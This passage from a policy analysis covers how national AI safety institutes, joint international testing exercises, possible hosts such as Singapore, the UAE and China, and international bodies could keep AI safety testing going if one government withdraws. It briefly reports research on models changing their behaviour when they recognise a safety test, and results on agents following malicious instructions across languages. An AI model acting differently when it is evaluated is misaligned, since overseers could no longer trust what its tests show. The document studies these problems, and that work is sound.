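The EU relies less on good relations with developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand a model's source code when the developer's written answers are not enough. The office would still need people who could use the code.

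### Competing for the same people

Qualified staff are probably harder to find than money. A legislature can double an institute's budget in one vote, but hiring can take much longer. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, published by tportal, reports that the EU safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte's hearing that the testers the US centre needs could easily earn more in private companies. He wants them to join the government for short periods.

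The institutes also compete with one another for staff. In July 2026 EU Careers (2026) advertised for technology specialists to develop benchmarks, run model evaluations and investigate breaches of the AI Act. UK AISI and the US centre need people with many of the same skills. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names three early recruits to the safety unit, one from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, one from Google and one from UK AISI.

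One person's move from London to Brussels is weak evidence about the overall flow, and the EU's lower salaries should make moves in the other direction more common. But eight think tanks have asked the Commission to enlarge its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The additional 124 people would outnumber UK AISI's current staff of roughly 100.

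If a new institute hired 30 specialists, ten of them from UK AISI, the two institutes together would have only 20 more specialists than before. UK AISI would lose about a tenth of its staff. The loss would be much worse if all ten came from one team, such as biology, because the remaining staff could not easily take over its work. Still, moving people has some value as a hedge even if it adds no capacity, because a British minister could no longer dismiss those ten.

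Institutes can also borrow experts. For the second joint test, Australia drew on researchers at Data61, a division of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. It can ask them to carry out evaluations. Borrowing is cheaper than keeping a permanent team, but it is a weaker backup if other institutes call on the same experts in an emergency.

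### What joint tests found

Duplication is useful mainly because institutes can catch one another's mistakes. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers each gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B a standard set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their results differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three had first shown the model eight worked examples.

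When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and that their programs extracted its final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British score of 94.8%. Singapore might never have noticed the problem if it had been the only tester.

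On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. This time the gap came from different approaches rather than a mistake. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score better shows the most the model can do, while the others may be closer to what a casual user would get.

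The teams' separate methods helped expose the mistake in the maths test, because a shared faulty program would have given them all the same wrong score. But they could trace the differences only by sharing their code and records.

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The report by Seah and colleagues lists 70 contributors from nine institutes, and it found problems that could affect anyone who uses the same tests:

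- Two AI models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language. They were usually more lenient than people.
- In the hacking tests, one agent ran into faults in the test environment in 13% of its failed attempts, and the other in 40%. The scores may therefore understate what the agents could do.
- One hacking task gave the agents the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

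Smaller institutes contributed knowledge that the larger ones lacked. Canada's Farsi speakers noticed that one agent resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English. They concluded that the agents were less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, not better at refusing them, and predicted that the agents would become less safe as their Farsi improved. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

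The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which strengthens the case for institutes that specialise in neglected languages. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose an African institute and a set of tests in more than 25 African languages. Such work need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues describe a study for which Sunbird AI, a Ugandan speech recognition group, used only about 20 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips.

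Specialisation saves money because each institute pays for fewer expert teams, but it leaves no backup. If Britain tested only for biological risks and France only for cyber risks, losing either institute would leave no one testing for that risk. Specialising in languages is less risky, since several institutes can keep a basic ability to test for the most dangerous uses.

An institute that takes part in a joint test may not be able to run one. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves, and found no documented runs by Canada or Kenya in any of the three exercises. The lead institute ran Kenya's fraud tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Canada's case suggests that national wealth isn't the only reason some members have no runs, although the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. If UK AISI and Singapore's institute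 both closed, it is unclear how many of the other members could organise an exercise on the same scale.

Although the United States took no part in the third exercise, the testers used a version of one hacking benchmark that the US centre had written and published. This is more encouraging, because nobody had to pay the fixed cost of that work again.

### How medicines regulators rely on one another

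Governments could save money by using another institute's results instead of repeating its tests. Medicines regulators already do this. Since July 2019, the United States and the EU have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Since January 2024, Britain has offered a faster route to approval for drugs that any of seven trusted foreign regulators has approved. Its regulator aims to decide simple cases within 60 days and others within 110.

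Drug regulators can rely on one another's work partly because companies must by law submit their evidence, and they use largely the same format in Europe, Japan and the United States. Regulators can also read one another's detailed reports under confidentiality agreements. American and European officials spent years checking each other's inspection systems before they relied on them. A regulator that relies on a foreign report still makes the final decision, so it keeps enough experts to understand the report and reject it if necessary. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the work, whereas AI safety institutes depend mostly on taxpayers.

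AI testing has only parts of this system. The EU can require developers to provide evidence, but UK AISI relies on their cooperation. The evidence is also hard to compare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without forcing every developer to make the same ones.

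The institutes have begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, check automated grades against human ones, and record each change to a test. It leaves open whether versions of tests that use less computing count as good practice, and small institutes would benefit greatly from an answer.

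But the guidance covers only the simplest kind of evaluation, in which a program grades a model's answers to an existing set of questions. It does not cover the evaluations that governments worried about weapons or loss of control need most: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

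The institutes would also need to inspect one another's work more regularly. The exchange of code and records in 2024 was a good start, but Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies.

AI models also change more easily than drugs. A drug approved in the United States usually has the same active ingredient when it is sold in Britain, but a developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight or offer different versions to different customers. A foreign institute's report may then describe a model that nobody uses any more. To rely on the report, a government would need to know which version the testers examined and when the developer last changed it.

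For now, relying on a foreign institute's results is most realistic for automated tests of open-weight models, because a second institute can download the same files and repeat a sample of the tests. For closed models, a government will have to trust the foreign institute much more. If it wants a usable backup, it will also save less money than it might expect, because it must keep enough staff and computing power to take over the testing when the foreign results stop.

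## Placing safety work in non-democratic or differently aligned states

A government that worries about Western institutes failing together could look for a backup in a country whose politics follow a different course. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China are the obvious candidates. A voter backlash against governments in Europe or America is unlikely to change policy in any of them. But a host that is independent of Western elections may still be unreliable or have no frontier models to test.

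### Low correlation is not low risk

Judged only on survival, an unstable state outside the alliance can be as good a backup as a stable ally if its institute's failures are independent of the home institute's. In the common-shock example, two allied institutes each fail with probability 0.2, and the probability that both fail is 0.1025. An independent host would give about the same protection even if it failed with probability 0.51, because 0.2 × 0.51 is also about 0.10.

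An independent host looks worse once we consider whether it can do the job. Suppose an ally that survives can take over a lost job with probability 0.9, which leaves a 0.11 chance that nobody does the job. To match that, an independent host that fails with probability 0.2 must be able to take over with probability 0.55 if it survives. If it fails with probability 0.4, that figure rises to 0.73.

A host country unaffected by Western elections can still depend on Western governments. If its safety centre uses chips and models from American companies, one decision in Washington could disable that centre and the US one at the same time.

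Governments that face no competitive election can reverse policy suddenly. China kept strict COVID-19 controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, less than two months after Xi Jinping won a third term as party leader. These governments can also block the publication of research. In March 2020 China required official approval for any research on the origins of the virus, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press.

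Democracies also silence scientists, as the US centre's staff found in June 2026, but the American press and Congress soon learned of the order silencing them. If an institute were in a state without a free press or an independent legislature, foreign governments might rely on it for months without knowing that officials were choosing which results to release.

The table compares the three states as hosts. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

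| | Singapore | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of policy | High | High at home, but American chip access is temporary | Usually high, with sudden reversals |
| Freedom to publish | Good on technical subjects | Poor on security | Good until officials object |
| Access to frontier models | Mostly after release | No known testing rights | Chinese models |
| Exposure to outside pressure | Moderate, from both powers | Very high, from the US | High, through US export controls |
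| Danger of misuse | Fairly low | High | High |

### Singapore

Singapore holds contested elections, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025. A change of government in the next decade seems unlikely.

Two bodies run Singapore's AI safety institute, according to Singapore AISI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, sets policy and deals with foreign partners, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. The institute specialises in AI agents and in testing across languages and cultures. It has studied with Canada whether AI graders judge consistently in different languages, and with South Korea whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies AI's effects on users, such as emotional dependence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies,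 cited the institute as a model for other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust in AI*.

Singapore's main weakness is its limited access to unreleased models. In June 2026 its media authority signed an agreement with Microsoft partly to explore ways of getting frontier models to test (The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models*). Anthropic's October agreement with Singapore's digital ministry covers testing but gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release, an Anthropic executive said in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

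Singapore also has little power to make the companies share information. K Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, asked them that month for "full transparency immediately" when incidents happen. He reported only a general "attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*.

Singapore tries to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on ties with China that countries could agree on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting without regulating AI the same way (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). That month Singapore also joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models.

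The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took the opposite view at a conference in Singapore in October, arguing that cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions". Anthropic, an American company, still signed its agreement on the sidelines of the same conference.

Capture is a less obvious risk. The state has invested in companies its institute would test. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. If the institute found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, publishing the finding could cost GIC money.

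A 2019 law also lets Singapore's ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. They are unlikely to use it against a benchmark score, but publishing a study of how chatbots discuss the country's politics would be riskier.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's most distinctive contribution so far is as a meeting place. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on which safety research matters most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides that research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and members of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes.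 They all took part as individuals, so the text does not bind any government or company.

The document argues that competitors have "areas of mutual interest" in which they can share research with little disadvantage to themselves, such as deciding how capable a model must be before its risks become unacceptable. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information.

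*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a second meeting, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Contributors this time included staff of Huawei, Alibaba and the Emirati company G42.

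Neither edition lists a contributor from the US centre, but American companies and academics took part, so the project could probably survive another change of policy in Washington. But agreeing on research priorities requires no secret information or early access to models, so the project's success is weak evidence that Singapore could take over UK AISI's testing.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has money and computing power but a much weaker record in safety work. In July 2025 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai was still making the case for founding an AI safety institute. MBRSG's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) listed the UAE's position as a trusted partner to competing AI powers as one of the country's advantages.

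That advantage is now harder to claim. The United States eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, after Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE*, reports that the new rule cites the UAE's help in the war.

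The rule lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. To continue after that, they must have become US companies or had their approval renewed. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) notes that even specialists in export controls do not know what the change would involve. If the two firms became American, an institute that used their computers would depend on companies under US control. Otherwise, American officials could still cut off the firms' supply of new chips. Either way, an institute in the UAE would be closely tied to American politics, even though the country's own rulers do not face competitive elections.

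War is another threat. Strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Any institute that rented computers there would need copies of its work in another country.

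The danger of misuse is also unusually high. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother. Tests of how well a model can break into networks would be useful to his security services as well as to people trying to prevent attacks. The Emirati investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which creates the same conflict of interest as GIC's stake does in Singapore.

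Foreign researchers have reason to be cautious too. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who was studying the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying. He denied the charge, and the president pardoned him within days.

### What Chinese safety bodies can contribute

China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which links existing research organisations. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the international network of institutes left China out when it began. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expected the association to face domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension.

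The association can connect foreigners with Chinese experts. At a large AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, it ran a session where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition* newsletter. In July 2026 it organised a closed meeting on evaluation and standards for critical infrastructure (Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)).

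Chinese research can also be useful without any formal partnership. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a safety test, a problem UK AISI also works on. Bengio and colleagues cite their work. Other scientists can repeat experiments like these on models they can download, so they can use the results without having to trust the Chinese government.

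Chinese evaluators could help most by testing Chinese open-weight models before release, which foreigners cannot do. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. An early warning would help every country, but it is unclear whether Beijing would let evaluators send one.

### What rivals can share

A study by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examines which technical work is safe to do with a rival. It considers four dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into shared software. The study applies these dangers to four kinds of work:

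| Work | Safer to share | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data centre security; hidden flaws that let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Definitions of an incident; good practice in managing risk | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A rival could use shared computers to build harmful systems |
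| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods that bring out a model's dangerous skills; secrets about weapons or national networks |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification mostly confirms a claim one side has already made, so it need not reveal much else. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Rivals could also develop verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws.

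Evaluations are a harder case because testers try to find the most a model can do. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into their products. A method that reveals a model's hacking skill can likewise show a rival how to improve its own model.

This complicates jurisdictional hedging, because the work that would be hardest to replace is not the easiest to share with a rival. If UK AISI closed, governments would most miss its tests of hacking and of unreleased models, which are some of the riskiest work to share. The study compares the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and its ratings are based on argument rather than a count of past leaks. Bucknall and colleagues also stress that rivals need not avoid cooperating on evaluations altogether.

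### The case for engagement and the case against

Supporters of engagement argue that an AI accident or attack can harm people in any country, so even competitors gain by preventing it. Bengio and colleagues take this view, as does Tan. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in favour of international rules. Beijing gives up little by making such statements, but they would make it easier to hold officials to their word. The US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

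Engagement also gives safety research a second scientific tradition. Teams that train different models in different languages can find mistakes that one group would miss, much as Singapore's testers discovered a scoring error by comparing their results with those of British and American teams. Western researchers already make use of this, and Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety.

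Opponents worry about security. In 2025 John Moolenaar, a Republican who chaired the US House committee on China, proposed denying federal research money to scientists who collaborate with institutions controlled by China and other adversaries. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. American critics of China also attacked the first sales of advanced chips to the UAE, Hindustan Times reports.

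Others object that a prestigious institution gives its host legitimacy. Human Rights Watch accused the UAE of using the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai to improve its image, and it could make the same complaint about an AI safety institute there. The objection is strongest against a permanent headquarters, whose staff would struggle to criticise the government that housed them, and much weaker against exchanging published methods.

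Export controls are a more immediate obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The academy is closely involved in a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on AI risk, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. One of its researchers still contributed to the Singapore Consensus a month after the listing. US export rules generally exempt published research, but giving a listed organisation unpublished testing software could require a licence.

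### What to place where

Singapore is a sensible place for meetings on research priorities, tests in Asian languages, and joint tests of open-weight models. It could also keep working copies of other institutes' tools, with staff who know how to use them. These activities need little secret information, and Singapore's institute already carries out several of them.

The UAE is better suited to supplying computing power than to hosting an institute. Evaluators could rent computers there to test models that anyone can download, if they kept copies of the results elsewhere and could change suppliers quickly. They should not put unreleased models or weapons-related tests on those computers.

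For China, the realistic aim is to work with its safety bodies, not to move Western safety work there. The best subjects for cooperation are definitions of incidents, verification methods, and warnings about Chinese models. Western governments should assume that the Chinese state can read anything they share and may stop the exchange at any time.

None of the three can currently replace UK AISI's testing of unreleased American models. Singapore has the best chance of doing so if developers give it early access. But even Britain briefly lost early access in September 2026, and if Singapore lost it, it would probably find it harder to regain.

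## International organisations as homes for safety science

An AI safety institute in one country depends on that country's government, and moving it to Singapore or the UAE would only make it depend on a different one. An international organisation belongs to several governments, so no single election should be able to close it. Governments have set up international bodies for AI safety science, but most of these bodies have little legal protection, and none tests unreleased models.

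### What protects an international body, and what undoes it

The most secure organisations rest on a treaty. A member can leave, usually after a notice period, but it cannot abolish the organisation or rewrite its purpose alone. Members also have a legal duty to pay assessed contributions, which are dues set by a formula. The staff work for the organisation, not for their home countries. Article 100 of the UN Charter, for example, forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government. A large membership helps too, because the other members can usually carry on if one leaves.

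Funding is a common weak point because the formula charges rich countries the most. The US share of the UN's regular budget is 22%, and in early 2026 the country owed more than $2 billion to that budget. If it paid nothing, the other members would have to pay 28% more to cover its share. A country that falls two full years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Losing that vote is a weak penalty for a government that wants the UN to do less.

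A member country can also disable an organisation by blocking appointments, without leaving or amending the treaty. The first Trump administration refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The Biden administration continued to refuse.

The effect of an international body's voting rules depends on whether its member governments tend to become hostile to it at the same time. Suppose the body has ten member governments, and each independently has a 0.2 chance of becoming hostile. If decisions need consensus, one hostile member can block new work, and the chance of having at least one is 0.89. If decisions need a majority, it takes six hostile members to take control, and the chance of that is 0.006.

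In the common-shock example, the chance of at least one hostile member falls to 0.63, but the chance of six or more rises to 0.17. Majority voting therefore protects a body well against one hostile member but much less well when many members turn hostile together. Consensus has an advantage in the second case, because a single loyal member can stop the others from formally closing the body.

### How long international organisations last

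*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. They lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them died within ten years of founding. From the 1970s to the 2000s, between 5% and 18% of existing organisations died in each decade. Given these rates, the 0.2 that earlier examples assumed for a national institute would be slightly high for a treaty organisation.

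The 39% figure overstates how much work stopped. In 101 of the 218 cases, the organisation merged with another or had a formal successor. Only 110, about a fifth of all those founded, ended through dissolution, expiry or neglect. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over to other institutions in 21 cases.

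Technical organisations survived better than most. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that their risk of death was about 40% lower than that of otherwise similar economic organisations. Only two of 19 technical organisations died as a result of the First World War, compared with nine of 12 European regional organisations. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members.

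AI safety science is technical work, which is encouraging, but governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter. Security organisations tended to die in periods of upheaval without being replaced. Deaths also came in clusters. The rate rose from 5% in the 1980s to 18% in the 1990s, when the Cold War ended. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause, so international organisations also face shared risks.

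An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie keeps its offices open and holds some meetings but makes little progress towards its goals. Gray attributed much of the difference to the quality of the staff and their freedom to make policy. The location of the headquarters matters because it affects who is willing to work there.

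*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) compared the designs of 150 organisations, of which 36 had died without being replaced or absorbed. The number of staff was the best predictor of survival. Only four organisations with more than 50 staff had died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. In the paper's statistical model, an organisation with a large staff since 1945 had about 0.11 times the risk of dying at any moment as a similar organisation with a small staff (the coefficient was −2.22, and e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11).

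That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.59. It may also exaggerate the effect of staff because, as Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge, governments give more staff to organisations they already want to keep. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. The study counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a large staff, so some poorly documented organisations may have been larger than it assumed.

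Treaty clauses that let members amend the rules or withdraw made no measurable difference to whether international organisations survived. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk of death in an organisation's early years and a lower risk after roughly the first decade. A new AI body therefore could not count on majority voting to help it survive its early years, when the risk is greatest.

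The evidence on populist governments is less direct. Debre and Dijkstra mention nationalist parties as a possible threat, but they tested only whether the members' average level of democracy predicted an organisation's death, and it did not. Many regional organisations kept their formal commitments to democracy and human rights while populists governed some of their members, but such commitments are easy to keep. A populist government may have more influence by staying and blocking decisions than by leaving. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary stayed in the EU and used the unanimity rule to hold up aid to Ukraine.

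### Four bodies for AI science

Four international bodies now do some of this work.

| Body | Founding act | Funding | Host | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Apparently staff time from UK AISI and Mila | London and Montreal | British ministers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | UN Secretariat, New York | US arrears; reappointment in 2029 |
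| OECD's AI work | OECD Convention, 1960 | Members' dues and voluntary grants | Paris | Consensus; the US as largest payer |
| Network of AI institutes | Statement of intent in Seoul, May 2024 | Each member's own budget | None; Britain coordinates | The members' own institutes |

Only the OECD is the kind of treaty organisation these studies count. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies created by other organisations, such as the UN panel, and cites earlier research which found that such bodies ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The survival figures are probably too optimistic for the other three.

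#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The writers had full discretion over the content. But the report lists only 14 secretariat staff, nine at UK AISI and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The British government presumably pays the nine at UK AISI, so a minister could remove most of the secretariat without consulting the other countries.

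The edition's contact address was at the British technology department, which Andy Burnham abolished five months after publication. The change did not necessarily harm the report, but other governments had no say in it. The report's licence offers some protection because it lets anyone reuse the text, although the British Crown owns it. Mila or another institution could prepare a new edition if the writers were willing to continue.

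American experts and companies stayed involved without their government. Academics at Harvard, Stanford and MIT helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers.

#### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has much wider political support. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. Like the Bengio report, the panel summarises existing research, and it publishes its assessments every year. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

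When the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote and called the panel "a significant overreach". Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, also complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reports. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

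The vote is some evidence that allies do not always follow the United States on AI institutions. Voting independently was easy in this case, though, because the panel imposes no duties on anyone and its supporters give up almost nothing.

The low cost is also a weakness. A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) gave the panel secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which would be disclosed. But disclosure alone would not make the panel independent of AI companies if it came to rely on their money.

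All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next US presidential term begins. With staggered terms, a hostile General Assembly could have replaced only some of the members at once. Disputes about particular members have already begun. Ukraine abstained in 2026 because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

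The UN panel and the Bengio report are also not fully interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the panel, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. This division avoids duplication, but if either ended, the other would not automatically cover its subjects.

#### The OECD

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, has the strongest legal position of the four. Its convention requires members to give a year's notice before leaving. Its members adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. It has thousands of staff, tracks reported AI incidents, and collects companies' accounts of how they manage risks. Bengio and colleagues used its research for their scenarios of AI progress.

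A large organisation can survive while one of its programmes shrinks. Part of the OECD's work relies on voluntary grants, and most decisions need every member to agree or abstain. The United States pays more than any other member, and it has won concessions on tax without leaving. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the United States. A year later the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it. The OECD could face similar pressure over AI risk reporting, and a count of surviving organisations would not show it.

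#### The network of institutes

The network that ran the joint tests is the least independent of the four. The United States was its first chair. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The change followed the renaming of the British and American institutes and made it easier for the United States to stay.

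The network has no treaty, budget or permanent staff of its own. It can coordinate national institutes, but it could not keep working if most of their governments closed them. Listing it alongside ten institutes as an eleventh safeguard would count the same capacity twice. Britain coordinates the network and houses most of the Bengio report's secretariat, so closing UK AISI would damage both.

In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record. By that measure, the evidence on the network is mixed. Its joint tests seem to have stopped in 2025, but it has since issued guidance on evaluation.

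### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. Many UN offices have no membership, so withdrawing from them meant ending American participation and funding as far as the law allowed.

None of the four AI bodies was on the list, and the order affected AI work only marginally. It covered the UN University, which does research on AI policy, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has worked on AI and human rights. It also covered the board of UN agency heads that set up the UN's working group on AI, which the July 2025 draft had named as a source of support for the scientific panel. Five weeks later the United States voted against the panel's members, so omission from the list did not mean approval.

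The most relevant organisation on the list was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people cite as a model for international AI assessments. It has kept working. When the first Trump administration stopped funding it in 2017, other governments raised their contributions. Before the 2026 order, American universities had already created their own route for nominating IPCC authors. A body that summarises published research can survive the loss of a large member fairly easily, because its authors are mostly unpaid and the research is public.

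The World Health Organization (WHO), which the United States left the same month under an earlier order, had more to lose because it runs programmes and employs thousands of people. Its members approved a 2026–27 budget 21% smaller than first planned, even after agreeing to raise their own dues. An international testing laboratory would be more like the WHO than the IPCC, since it would have to pay for staff and computing power every month.

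*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that leave. But the departure of a leading regional power is associated with the organisation's survival, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. That association may partly reflect which organisations powerful countries choose to leave, but it suggests that an American exit matters most if other countries follow.

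A few countries have followed the United States out of international organisations. Argentina announced that it would leave the WHO about two weeks after Trump ordered the US withdrawal, and Israel cut ties with several UN bodies within days of the January 2026 list. Most American allies stayed in both cases. These exits look much less correlated than the changes of tone on AI in early 2025, perhaps because a small country that leaves an organisation loses influence it cannot easily replace.

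### Could an international body test unreleased models?

The Bengio report and the UN panel summarise published research, so nobody can stop them by withholding a model. Testing unreleased models, however, depends on the developers' cooperation. Some members of the network have that cooperation, but only under their own national agreements.

The most ambitious proposal is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar for superintelligence in 2023. The UN's advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend one at that stage.

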